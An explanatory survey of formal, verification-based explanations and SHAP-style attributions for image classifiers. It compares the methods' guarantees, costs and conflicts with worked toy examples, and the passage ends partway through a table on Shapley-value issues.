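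On a small convolutional network for MNIST, VeriX+ alone took 57 seconds and gave explanations averaging 160 pixels. Running FAME first and finishing with VeriX+ reduced this to 34 seconds and 114 pixels. On a fully connected traffic-sign network, the time fell from 56 seconds to nine, but the explanations grew from 313 pixels to 333. The paper says that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but the traffic-sign result is an exception.

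### Proving things about a smaller network

Bassan and colleagues shrink the network instead. Their method, abstraction-refinement, merges units that behave alike and calculates the error this could cause. The smaller network then outputs a range for each label's score that contains the original network's score. If the range for the original label lies above all the others, the proof holds for the original network too.

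If the ranges overlap, the merging may have caused the overlap, so the program runs the suspected witness through the original network. If the label changes, the pixel must stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program splits some of the merged units and tries again.

The paper shows this on a toy network with three inputs and two labels, using a simplified calculation. The original network gives the labels scores of 15 and 46, so it predicts the second label. When input 3 is fixed and the other two are free, the merged network gives ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59. These overlap, so the test fails. After one split, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55. They no longer overlap, which proves that fixing input 3 is enough to keep the prediction the same, without going back to the full network.

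Bassan and colleagues ran the deletion algorithm with and without merging. They measured the average time it took to finish, and separately how many pixels were left in the explanation when they stopped it early:

| Images | Time, full network | Time, merged networks | Early stop | Pixels left, full network | Pixels left, merged networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 seconds | 122 seconds | 100 seconds | 409 | 204 |
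| CIFAR-10 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes | 1,000 seconds | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 10,000 seconds | 502 | 231 |

Given unlimited time, both versions reach the same explanation if they test the pixels in the same order, so the smaller sets after an early stop show faster progress towards that explanation. The set guarantees the label at every stage, so stopping early is legitimate, though the resulting set may not be minimal. The sizes also varied a lot from image to image, with a standard deviation of 234 pixels on GTSRB for the merged version.

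We shouldn't expect these numbers to match those from the other papers, because the networks, verifiers and stopping rules differ. For example, an explanation of an MNIST digit has about 111 pixels in Boumazouza's talk and 204 in this table. An explanation's size means little unless we also know the network and the value of ε.

### When the solver runs out of time

When a query times out, keeping the pixel is the safe choice, because freeing it without proof could break the guarantee. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain many pixels that nobody has shown to be necessary.

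De Palma and Urban saw an extreme case of this on their largest network, which has seven layers. They limited the solver to 60 seconds per query, and explanations of MNIST digits took around four hours each and kept 452 pixels on average. All of those pixels were kept because the solver timed out, not because it found a witness.

Their remedy is to sort the pixels into three groups. Some the verifier proves safe to free, some produce a witness, and the rest are unknown. When the program tests later pixels, it also lets the unknown ones vary. This gives it more ways to change the label, so witnesses become much easier to find:

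| Network and images | Method | Pixels in explanation | With a witness | Unknown | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, MNIST | Standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 minutes |
| Three layers, MNIST | Three groups | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| Seven layers, MNIST | Standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 4 hours |
| Seven layers, MNIST | Three groups | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 minutes |
| Seven layers, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 7 hours |
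| Seven layers, CIFAR-10 | Three groups | 733 | 467 | 266 | 1.8 hours |

The averages for the seven-layer network come from only three images in each collection, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But the difference between no witnesses and hundreds is probably not due to chance.

A witness proves slightly less here than in the standard algorithm, because it may change unknown pixels as well as the pixel under test, while the final explanation holds those unknown pixels fixed. So it doesn't prove that the explanation would fail without the tested pixel. In a small example from De Palma and Urban, the standard method frees an input that the new method keeps. They argue that the new result is still more informative, because it separates pixels with a demonstrated role from pixels the solver couldn't decide. In one of their pictures, the pixels with witnesses cover a small part of a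 digit and suggest a recognisable change to it, while the standard explanation covers a large part of the image.

Batch testing also loses its advantage on networks of this size. On the seven-layer MNIST network, splitting groups in half took about 9,200 seconds, compared with about 8,000 for testing pixels one by one. When most pixels end up in the explanation, most groups fail the test and the queries on them are wasted. De Palma and Urban's program, FaVeX, starts with groups and switches to single pixels after the first single-pixel test that fails. It also begins each search for a witness from the most promising image in the previous search, which saves a lot of work because consecutive queries differ by only one pixel.

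FAME's largest test was on a ResNet, a network with shortcut connections between layers, trained on CIFAR-10. The allowed change, ε, was 2/255, or two brightness steps. VeriX+ with its exact solver consistently timed out or ran out of memory. FAME finished on every image, and its main stage took about 32 minutes on average. A single round of batch freeing released between five and six of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds raised this to 476.

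The paper then gives 241 freed pixels as the average for the complete procedure, which is odd, because the later steps should only free more. Even on the better figure, more than half the image stays in the explanation. The proofs show that two-step changes to the other pixels can't alter the label given by a compact network built as a test case for verifiers. This is an advance, since exact methods gave no result, but a person looking at the picture wouldn't learn much about why the network classified it as a cat.

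*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) avoids much of the computation by using an easier kind of network, one that adds up the outputs of separate small networks, each with a single input. The method needs far fewer queries, and each query takes less computation. According to the paper, verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, and Bassan and colleagues report the same limit for their own method.

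### A proof about an imitation

ASTERYX, the system by Boumazouza and colleagues, keeps the strong condition that free pixels may take any value. It makes the problem manageable by explaining a surrogate, a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier near one image.

In the MNIST experiments, the classifiers were binarised neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only two values. Each one recognised a single digit and answered "yes" or "no". To explain one prediction, ASTERYX goes through these steps:

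1. It collects images from the dataset that differ from the original in at most 250 pixels. There were about 200 of these on average.
2. It runs the network on each of them and records the label.
3. It trains a random forest of ten decision trees to reproduce those labels.
4. It translates the forest into clauses, which are statements joined by "or" that must all be true together.
5. It computes the explanations from these clauses, as minimal subsets of the pixel statements.

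The translation is simple for a single tree. Each path from the top of the tree to a "no" describes a combination of pixel values that gives the answer "no", so the tree outputs "yes" exactly when the image follows none of these paths. Take a tree for the four-pixel classifier that tests pixel 4, then pixel 1, then pixel 3. One path to "no" has pixel 4 dark. The other has pixel 4 bright and pixels 1 and 3 dark. Ruling out both gives

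*x*<sub>4</sub> ∧ (¬*x*<sub>4</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>1</sub> ∨ *x*<sub>3</sub>)

where ¬ means "not". This is true for the same images as the original formula. A further set of clauses counts the trees' votes.

The resulting formula is small for a solver. The average forest took between 1,979 and 2,481 variables and between 5,540 and 6,856 clauses, depending on the digit, and the translation took about a second. Listing the counterfactuals took longer because there were so many. The classifier for the digit 8 had an average of 4,846 per image, found in 2.4 seconds, while the one for the digit 5 had 99,174 and took 78 seconds. One image had more than 640,000. The authors accept that nobody could make sense of so many, so they use scores to pick out the important explanations and pixels.

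ASTERYX uses the hitting-set result to get sufficient reasons from the list of counterfactuals, which works only if the list is complete. Some searches for the digits 2 and 5 reached the ten-minute limit, so their lists may be incomplete. A set that hits every counterfactual on a partial list may miss one that isn't on it, so the set isn't guaranteed to be sufficient, even for the forest.

The bigger problem is that the forest only approximates the network. The two agreed on between 93% and 99% of images, depending on the digit, but the paper doesn't report whether these included images that the forest hadn't trained on. Either way, they were all ordinary digits from the dataset. A sufficient reason applies to every image that matches it, nearly all of which look like static, and nobody has compared the forest with the network on those. Boumazouza's later paper, FAME, acknowledges that guarantees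 obtained from surrogates don't necessarily hold for the original model.

A counterfactual computed for the forest is easy to check on the network by inverting its pixels, running the network once, and seeing whether the label changes. If it does, those pixels can change the network's answer, although a smaller set of them might too. There is no such quick check for a sufficient reason, because confirming it for the network would take the kind of query that the forest was meant to avoid.

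The explanations can also miss pixels that the network relies on. If none of the forest's trees test a pixel, it has no effect on the forest's output and can't appear in any explanation. Ten trees trained on about 200 images are unlikely to need all 784 pixels, so ASTERYX's pictures may look tidy partly because of the forest rather than the network.

Surrogates and the merged networks of Bassan and colleagues both replace the classifier with something simpler. Merging also bounds the worst possible error, so a proof about the small network holds for the large one. A surrogate forest that is 95% accurate has no such bound, so a proof about the forest may not hold for the classifier.

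### One fixed filling

The option that takes the least computation is to fill the free pixels in one way, such as all black, and run the classifier once to see if the label stays the same. This needs no solver and no access to the network's internals, so it works on networks of any size. Bassan and colleagues list work by Hana Chockler and colleagues among the approaches that save computation by redefining sufficiency.

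Chockler, Joseph Halpern and David Kelly use a theory of causation to treat pixels as possible causes of the label, and claim that their causal explanations are equivalent to abductive ones. Whether they are depends on which values the definition considers for the pixels outside the explanation. If the label must stay the same for all possible values, the condition is the same as for a sufficient reason, but if it must stay the same only when those pixels are black, the condition is generally much weaker.

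The two can still coincide, as they do in the four-pixel example. Brightening a pixel there never turns a "yes" into a "no", so if the answer is "yes" with the pixels outside a set black, it stays "yes" whatever values those pixels take. The smallest sets that pass the test with black are {1, 4} and {3, 4}, which are also the sufficient reasons.

Few image classifiers behave like that. Extra ink can turn a 1 into a 3, so brightening a pixel sometimes counts for a label and sometimes against it. Darwiche and Hirth's three-pixel classifier, for example, outputs "yes" when the third pixel is bright and the first two match. If we start from an all-bright image and paint the first two pixels black, they still match, so the answer is still "yes" and {3} passes the test. But {3} isn't a sufficient reason, because darkening only one of those pixels gives a "no".

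The deletion algorithm also becomes less dependable. It relies on the fact that a set of pixels that guarantees the label still does so when more pixels are added. Sets that pass with a black filling don't always keep passing. {3} passes but {1, 3} fails, because the first pixel is then bright and the second black. Starting from all three pixels, the algorithm keeps them all because removing any one changes the answer, so it never tests {3} alone.

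The result also depends on the filling. Filling the removed pixels with white restores the all-bright four-pixel image whichever pixels are kept, so even the empty set passes.

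## How SHAP assigns a value to each pixel

A Shapley value is one player's share of a joint payoff. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for calculating it in 1953, and researchers had used it to explain classifiers before Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME, all express an explanation as a starting number plus one number for each feature. Shapley's rule is the only one of this form that meets their three conditions, and they proposed several ways to estimate its values.

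The pixels of an image are the players, and the payoff is the classifier's score for one class, such as the probability it gives to "8". Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals depend only on the label, so they would stay the same if a network became more confident without changing any of its labels, but its SHAP values would change.

### The formula and its axioms

Let *N* be the set of all *n* pixels and *S* a set of pixels that we keep. Let *w*(*S*), the worth of *S*, be the score the classifier gives when it has only the pixels in *S* to go on. (Most papers write this as *v*, which here already stands for the original image.) The SHAP value of pixel *i* is

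*φ*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *w*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *w*(*S*) ]

The second bracket is the pixel's marginal contribution, the change in the score when pixel *i* is added to *S*. The sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain pixel *i*, and |*S*| is the number of pixels in *S*.

The first bracket is a weight. The pixels can be added to an empty image one at a time in *n*! different orders, and the weight is the fraction of those orders in which exactly the pixels in *S* come before pixel *i*. In a four-pixel image, for example, two of the 24 orders start with pixel 4 and then pixel 1, so pixel 1's contribution to the set {4} has a weight of 2/24. The SHAP value is therefore the pixel's average contribution over all orders.

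Shapley showed that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: efficiency, symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity. *Combining Counterfactuals With Shapley Values To Explain Image Models* (Lahiri, Alipour and colleagues, 2022) describes the first three.

Efficiency means that the SHAP values add up to *w*(*N*) − *w*(∅), the score for the whole image minus the score with every pixel missing. If a classifier's score for a 784-pixel image of a digit is 0.95, and its score with every pixel missing is 0.10, the 784 SHAP values add up to 0.85.

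Under symmetry, two pixels get the same value if they make the same contribution to every set of other pixels. For example, if either of two pixels would be enough to produce the classifier's output, they share the credit equally.

A null player is a pixel that never changes the score, and its SHAP value is zero. Null players include pixels that the network ignores and pixels whose replacement is identical to the original. If missing pixels are replaced with black, every pixel that was already black gets a SHAP value of zero, however much the network relies on it being black. A pixel that does change the score can also get zero, if its positive and negative contributions cancel out.

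Additivity means that if a score is the sum of two other scores, a pixel's value for that score is the sum of its values for the other two. So if a system averages the scores of two networks, its heatmap is the average of their heatmaps. Additivity also means that a pixel's exact values for the ten digits must add up to zero, because the ten probabilities always add up to 1. A pixel that counts in favour of "8" must therefore count against at least one other digit.

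Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula differently, from three conditions. "Local accuracy" corresponds to efficiency, and "missingness" gives no credit to features that are absent from the input. "Consistency" requires that if a pixel contributes at least as much in a second model as in the first, whichever other pixels we keep, its value must not be lower in the second.

### Filling in the missing pixels

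All of this takes *w*(*S*) as given, but a network for MNIST digits needs 784 pixel values as input. To evaluate a subset of 60 pixels, we have to fill in the other 724. The value function is the rule for filling them in, and the axioms don't determine which rule to use.

Lundberg and Lee define the worth as a conditional expectation:

*w*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*z*) | *z*<sub>j</sub> = *v*<sub>j</sub> for every *j* in *S* ]

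Here *f* is the classifier's score for the chosen class, and E is the average over images *z* that match the original at every pixel in *S*. This average is hard to calculate, because a dataset will rarely contain a second image that matches the original on even a few dozen inked pixels. SHAP therefore simplifies the calculation in two steps. If the pixels are independent, the values for pixels outside *S* can come from any other image in the dataset. If the network is also linear, a single average image can replace those images.

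The first simplification gives the marginal value function, which averages the network's scores over composite images, such as the right half of a 5 joined to the left half of a 7. The second gives a fixed baseline, which needs only one run of the network per set of pixels. Other common baselines are black, grey and a blurred copy of the image.

Lahiri and colleagues point out that conditioning and marginalising both have known problems, and that the average input may not be sensible, as with MNIST digits, whose average is a grey smudge.

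Their alternative uses faces made by an image generator and treats five attributes, such as age and baldness, as the players. The generator either leaves each attribute alone or changes it, so the method compares the original generated face, which is the reference, with a generated counterfactual image. In one example, the generator made a person balder, older and more masculine, with less makeup and less blond hair. A classifier's score for "attractiveness", one of the labels in its training data, fell from 0.73 to 0.12. Baldness accounted for 0.34 of the fall and age for 0.28. This method needs no composites, but it assigns values to attributes, so it can't show which pixels mattered.

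### The four-pixel image, worked twice

The four-pixel classifier outputs "yes" when pixel 4 and at least one of pixels 1 and 3 are bright. In the image to explain, all four pixels are bright. A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0.

Suppose first that each missing pixel is dark or bright at random, with equal probability. The worth of a set is then the probability of a "yes". With every pixel missing, pixel 4 is bright half the time, and at least one of pixels 1 and 3 is bright three quarters of the time, so the worth is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Now suppose instead that missing pixels are always dark. The worths are:

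| Pixels kept | Worth, random filling | Worth, dark baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 0 |
| 1 only, or 3 only | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 only | 3/4 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 and 4, or 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |

Pixel 2 never changes the worth, so its value is zero and we can leave it out. That leaves six orders for the other three pixels. The next table gives each pixel's contribution in each order:

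| Order | Pixel 1, random | Pixel 3, random | Pixel 4, random | Pixel 1, dark | Pixel 3, dark | Pixel 4, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 4 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 1, 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 3, 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/12 | 1/12 | 11/24 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

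For example, with random filling, if the pixels are added in the order 4, 1, 3, pixel 4 raises the worth from 3/8 to 3/4, pixel 1 raises it to 1, and pixel 3 adds nothing.

With random filling, pixels 1 to 4 get values of 1/12, 0, 1/12 and 11/24. These add up to 5/8, the final score of 1 minus the starting worth of 3/8. With a dark baseline, the pixels get 1/6, 0, 1/6 and 2/3, which add up to 1. Pixel 4's share of the total drops from 73% to 67%, although the classifier and the image are the same. With a bright baseline, every set has a worth of 1, so all four values are zero and the heatmap is blank.

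### Reading the colours

SHAP pictures usually show positive values in red and negative ones in blue. A pixel is red if its actual value, compared with the filling, raises the score for the chosen class on average. The colour does not show how bright the pixel is in the original image. In an example from the SHAP software's README, the blank middle of a handwritten 0 is important evidence for "0".

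Each picture shows the SHAP values for one class. SHAP's *Front Page DeepExplainer MNIST Example* shows a row of ten pictures for each digit image, one for each class from 0 to 9, and the same pixel can be red in one and blue in another. A red pixel in the "3" picture for an image of an 8 is evidence for "3", even though the classifier didn't assign that label.

The strength of a colour depends on the scale. *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Binary MNIST Model using KernelSHAP*, a tutorial for another explanation package, DIANNA, uses a scale that runs from blue through white to red, with its two ends equally far from zero, so white means zero. If software sets the ends separately for each image, a deep red in one image may stand for a smaller value than a pale red in another.

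### KernelSHAP and regions

An MNIST image has 2<sup>784</sup> sets of pixels, so no program can go through them all. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the values from a sample. On larger images it usually works on regions, often patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours known as superpixels:

1. Divide the image into *M* regions.
2. Choose some sets of regions to keep and fill in the rest.
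3. Run the classifier on each of the resulting images.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the score from which regions were present. The coefficient for each region is its estimated SHAP value.

The fit gives a set of *k* regions the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*) ]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of sets of that size. With 50 regions, all the sets that keep just one region have a combined weight of 1, while all those that keep 25 have a combined weight of about 0.08. Very small and very large sets matter most because they show most directly what one region does alone, or what the image loses without it. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the values to add up correctly.

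If the regression included every set, it would return the exact Shapley values for the regions. In practice it uses a small fraction of the sets, because even fifty regions have about 10<sup>15</sup> of them. Lundberg and Lee used only 50,000 samples for their MNIST picture, which used single pixels instead of larger regions.

A patch is red if keeping all of it raises the score on average. Its pixels all have the same colour because the method never tested them separately, so the whole patch would be red even if the network relied on only one corner.

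### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

KernelSHAP needs only the classifier's outputs. DeepSHAP also uses the network's internal calculations, which makes it much faster. It compares each unit's output for the image with its output for a reference image, then passes the credit for the difference back through the layers to the pixels. The software's MNIST example uses 100 randomly chosen training images as references and averages the results.

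DeepSHAP approximates how credit passes through the ReLUs. For example, suppose a unit outputs max(0, −1 + 3*a* + *b*), where pixels *a* and *b* are both 1 in the image and 0 in the reference. The sum inside the unit rises from −1 to 3, an increase of 4, but the output rises only from 0 to 3. DeepSHAP therefore scales each pixel's part of the increase by 3/4, so *a* gets 2.25 and *b* gets 0.75.

The exact Shapley values differ from DeepSHAP's. Pixel *a* adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its exact value is the average, 2.5. Pixel *b* adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5. Both methods give values that add up to 3, but DeepSHAP treats the unit as a straight line between the two points and ignores the bend between them. Small errors like this one can build up over many layers. A red pixel has the same meaning as before, except that the references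 supply the values for missing pixels.

GradientSHAP uses gradients, which measure how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. According to the documentation for Captum, a library of explanation methods, the program adds a little random noise to the image, picks a random reference and a random point on the path between the two, and computes the gradient there. It then multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the image and the reference, and averages the results over many repetitions. The method assumes that pixels are independent and that a linear explanation is adequate.

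The SHAP library's documentation traces this method to Aumann–Shapley values, a version of Shapley's rule for infinitely many players. Shapley's rule switches pixels on one at a time, but here they all fade in together along the path, so the network's scores for partly faded images affect the result.

The four-pixel classifier shows this when extended to grey pixels. One extension is *x*<sub>4</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>). When every pixel has brightness *t*, pixel 4's gradient is 2*t* − *t*<sup>2</sup>, which averages 2/3 as *t* goes from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). That is pixel 4's exact SHAP value for a dark baseline. Another extension, *x*<sub>4</sub> × max(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>), gives the same output on every black-and-white image, but its gradient for pixel 4 is *t*, which averages 1/2. So a red pixel in a GradientSHAP picture means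 that the score tends to rise as the pixel changes from its reference value to its actual one, which isn't quite the same as the effect of switching it on.

### PartitionSHAP and its hierarchy

PartitionSHAP cuts the image in half, then cuts each half in half, and so on, always across the longer side. When it values the parts of one half, it treats the other half as a block that is either all present or all missing, and averages the two cases. The results are Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups.

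Grouping pixels into a hierarchy greatly reduces the number of times the classifier must run. According to the SHAP documentation, the running time for a balanced hierarchy grows with the square of the number of features, which for 784 pixels would be roughly 615,000 runs. Even that is usually too many. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) describes how the program works within a fixed limit, 100 to 1,000 runs in the paper's tests, by repeatedly splitting the region with the largest total value. When the program reaches the limit, it divides each remaining region's value equally among its pixels.

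This explains why the pictures look blocky. Large pale rectangles are areas that the program didn't examine closely. A region with strong positive and negative parts can have a total near zero, so the program may never split it, and neither will show in the picture.

The grouping can also change the values when the budget is unlimited. Suppose the four pixels form a square, with 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 below them. With a dark baseline, the values are:

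| Method | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Owen values, rows first | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Owen values, columns first | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Pixel 1 contributes only if pixel 4 is present and pixel 3 is missing. If the first cut separates the rows, this never happens, because pixels 3 and 4 are always present or missing together when the program calculates pixel 1's value. Pixel 1 therefore gets a value of zero, although it has the same role as pixel 3 and belongs to a sufficient reason.

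*Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) makes a related criticism, showing that both rectangular cuts and a popular kind of superpixel break consistency properties a hierarchy should have. It proposes a different segmentation. The problem doesn't arise for linear models, because their Owen and Shapley values are the same.

### Regions that follow the image

ShapBPT keeps the Owen calculation but replaces PartitionSHAP's rectangles with regions based on the image. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges two neighbouring regions, choosing the pair that scores lowest on a combination of colour variation, area and perimeter. The merges form a tree, and its larger regions tend to follow the edges of objects. The program then works down the tree from the top, splitting the regions with the largest values. The main experiment uses a uniform grey for missing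 pixels, and red and blue mean the same as in PartitionSHAP.

In seven experiments, Rashid and colleagues found that ShapBPT generally did better than PartitionSHAP and several other methods. Two of their four measures compare the highlighted area with a hand-drawn outline of the object. It isn't clear that this is a fair test of an explanation, since a classifier may rely on the background. For one network, most of the other methods gave a lot of importance to the background, while ShapBPT concentrated it on the object. Rashid and colleagues treat this as a success, but if the network did use the background, the other methods' explanations may have been more accurate.

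In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) tested ShapBPT and rectangular cuts by adding or deleting pixels in order of importance and tracking the classifier's score. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, ShapBPT did better at deletion (0.175 against 0.280, lower is better) but worse at insertion (0.792 against 0.847, higher is better). Following the edges of objects, as ShapBPT does, doesn't seem to help on every measure.

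The players in MorphoSHAP are shapes, which are connected areas darker or brighter than their surroundings, with any holes filled in. Any two shapes are either separate or nested. A pixel turns mid-grey only when every shape containing it is missing, and pixels outside all the shapes never change. MorphoSHAP estimates each shape's value with KernelSHAP. On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP scored 0.126 for deletion and 0.876 for insertion, better than the other methods, though ShapBPT beat it on some measures for other datasets. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that MorphoSHAP may be less effective when a classifier relies on fine texture.

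A pixel's value in the heatmap is the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it. If a small shape with a value of +0.2 lies inside a large one with a value of −0.3, the small shape's pixels get −0.1 and appear blue, even though the small shape supports the class. The pixel values don't add up to the score, because each shape's full value goes to every pixel in it.

### Exact values for neural networks

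Computing exact SHAP values for neural networks is #P-hard, which researchers consider even harder than NP-hard. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) still computed exact values for some networks by using bound propagation, the same kind of calculation that incomplete verifiers use to find sufficient reasons.

The program sorts the sets of pixels into branches by which pixels they must include or exclude. For each branch, it calculates a lower and an upper bound on the pixel's contribution, multiplies both bounds by the branch's total weight, and adds up the results. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits a branch in two and repeats the calculation.

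For pixel 1 in the four-pixel image, with a dark baseline, three branches are enough:

| Branch | Total weight | Contribution of pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 4 missing | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pixels 3 and 4 both kept | 1/3 | 0 |
| Pixel 4 kept, pixel 3 missing | 1/6 | 1 |

The value is 1/6, as before, but the program has dealt with three branches instead of eight separate sets.

On an MNIST digit divided into an 8 by 8 grid, the program found the exact values for all 64 regions in 34 seconds, although there are 2<sup>64</sup> sets of regions. After 25 seconds the bounds were already tight enough to show the pattern. Boetius and colleagues attribute the speed to the score being constant across many sets. The black baseline probably helped, because a blank region looks the same whether it is present or missing. However, the program couldn't find tight bounds on three tables of data with fewer than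 60 features.

Researchers can also check the estimators against exact values. LeverageSHAP, a 2025 method that samples sets more efficiently, had smaller errors than KernelSHAP on tabular data with up to 2<sup>25</sup> sets.

Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied when exact SHAP values can be computed quickly for binarised networks, the kind that ASTERYX explains. Limiting the number of layers doesn't make the problem easy, but if the width of the layers is limited, computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This result is theoretical, and networks for images tend to be wide.

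*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) trains a simpler surrogate model to imitate the original and computes the surrogate's Shapley values exactly. In tests on tabular data, this was 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling methods. As with ASTERYX's random forests, the values are exact only for the surrogate, so their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the surrogate matches it.

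## Why the same image can get conflicting explanations

SHAP and the logic-based explanations don't conflict on the all-bright image used so far. With random filling, SHAP gives pixel 2 a value of zero and pixels 1, 3 and 4 positive values, and those three are also the relevant pixels, the ones in the sufficient reasons and counterfactuals. A conflict appears with a simpler classifier, which Marques-Silva uses in a talk to show what makes a pixel irrelevant. It outputs "yes" if any of its four pixels is bright, and only pixel 4 is bright in the image being explained.

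Keeping pixel 4 bright guarantees a "yes" whatever the other pixels are, and darkening it gives a "no". So {4} is the only sufficient reason and the only counterfactual. Pixels 1, 2 and 3 are irrelevant, which means "absolutely unimportant" on Marques-Silva's slide.

With random filling, the worth of a set is again the probability of a "yes". Any set that includes pixel 4 has a worth of 1. For the other sets, the worth depends on how many of the three dark pixels they contain:

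| Dark pixels kept | Worth without pixel 4 | Effect of adding another dark pixel | Effect of adding pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15/16 | −1/16 | +1/16 |
| 1 | 7/8 | −1/8 | +1/8 |
| 2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| 3 | 1/2 | none left to add | +1/2 |

Pixel 4 is equally likely to come first, second, third or last in an order, so its SHAP value is the plain average of the last column, 15/64. A dark pixel such as pixel 1 has no effect if it comes after pixel 4. It comes before pixel 4 with no other dark pixel ahead of it in 1/4 of the orders, with one ahead in 1/6 and with two ahead in 1/12. Its value is therefore

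−(1/4 × 1/16 + 1/6 × 1/8 + 1/12 × 1/4) = −11/192

and pixels 2 and 3 get the same. The four values add up to 1/16, the final score of 1 minus the starting worth of 15/16.

Other fillings give different answers for the same image and classifier:

| Filling | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −11/192 | −11/192 | −11/192 | 15/64 |
| Dark baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
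| Bright baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the dark baseline, SHAP highlights the same pixel as the logic-based sets. With the bright baseline, the heatmap is blank. With random filling, pixel 4 is red and the other three are blue, each about a quarter as strong as pixel 4. The blue makes sense because a dark pixel lowers the chance that some pixel is bright.

### Four sources of conflict

Part of the conflict arises because a sufficient reason must guarantee the classifier's answer, while SHAP values are based on averages. If the same classifier reads a 784-pixel image with one bright pixel, that pixel is still the only sufficient reason. But a random image of this size almost certainly contains a bright pixel, so the worth is already 1 − 1/2<sup>784</sup> with no pixels kept. The SHAP value of the one bright pixel falls to about 0.0013, and the other 783 pixels together get about −0.0013.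 The empty set doesn't guarantee a "yes" because one of the 2<sup>784</sup> possible images is all dark, but that image barely changes the average.

The filling is a separate source, as the table shows. Sufficient reasons don't depend on a filling, because they cover every possible one.

Estimation error is another source of conflict. If a program tried only the order 4, 1, 2, 3, it would give pixel 4 a value of 1/16 and the others zero. If it tried only 1, 2, 3, 4, pixel 4 would get 1/2 and pixel 3 would get −1/4. More samples shrink this error but don't affect the other sources of conflict. Marques-Silva cites experiments that found little to no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP software. Some of that mismatch could come from how missing pixels are filled in, since the software draws replacement values from background data the user supplies.

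Finally, one of the explanations may describe a surrogate instead of the classifier itself. Suppose a surrogate for the any-bright classifier is trained on a few images in which the answer happens to be "yes" exactly when pixel 4 is bright, and learns that rule. For the original image, it gives the correct sufficient reason, {4}. For an all-bright image, it gives {4} as both the sufficient reason and the counterfactual. But the real classifier has four sufficient reasons for that image, one per pixel, and darkening pixel 4 alone doesn't change its answer. The surrogate's SHAP values also differ from the real classifier's. With random filling, they are 0, 0, 0 and 1/2 for the original image, so the blue pixels disappear. ASTERYX computes its sets from a random forest, so when they differ from SHAP values for the network, the forest may be the cause.

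### The argument that Shapley values mislead

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, think the conflict shows a fault in SHAP. Their argument has five premises:

1. A feature that belongs to no sufficient reason belongs to no counterfactual either.
2. Such a feature is never needed to keep the prediction, or to change it.
3. A measure of importance should therefore give it a zero, and should give every relevant feature something other than zero.
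4. People take Shapley values to be a measure of this kind.
5. For some classifiers and inputs, exact Shapley values break the rule in premise 3.

They conclude that Shapley values can mislead the people who rely on them. Because premise 5 is about exact values, better estimation wouldn't help.

The first two premises follow from the hitting-set result. For premise 4, they quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who applied Shapley values to classifiers in 2010 and wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. They support premise 5 with proofs and examples, which they sort into five issues. Marques-Silva's talk counts how often each one occurs among all 65,536 classifiers with four yes/no inputs. Each has 16 possible images, which makes 1,048,576 pairs of a classifier and an image:

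| Issue | What happens | Classifiers with at least one case | Share of all pairs, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | An irrelevant pixel gets a non-zero value | 99.67% | 75% |
| I2 | An irrelevant pixel gets a larger value than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 10% |
| I3 | A relevant pixel gets zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
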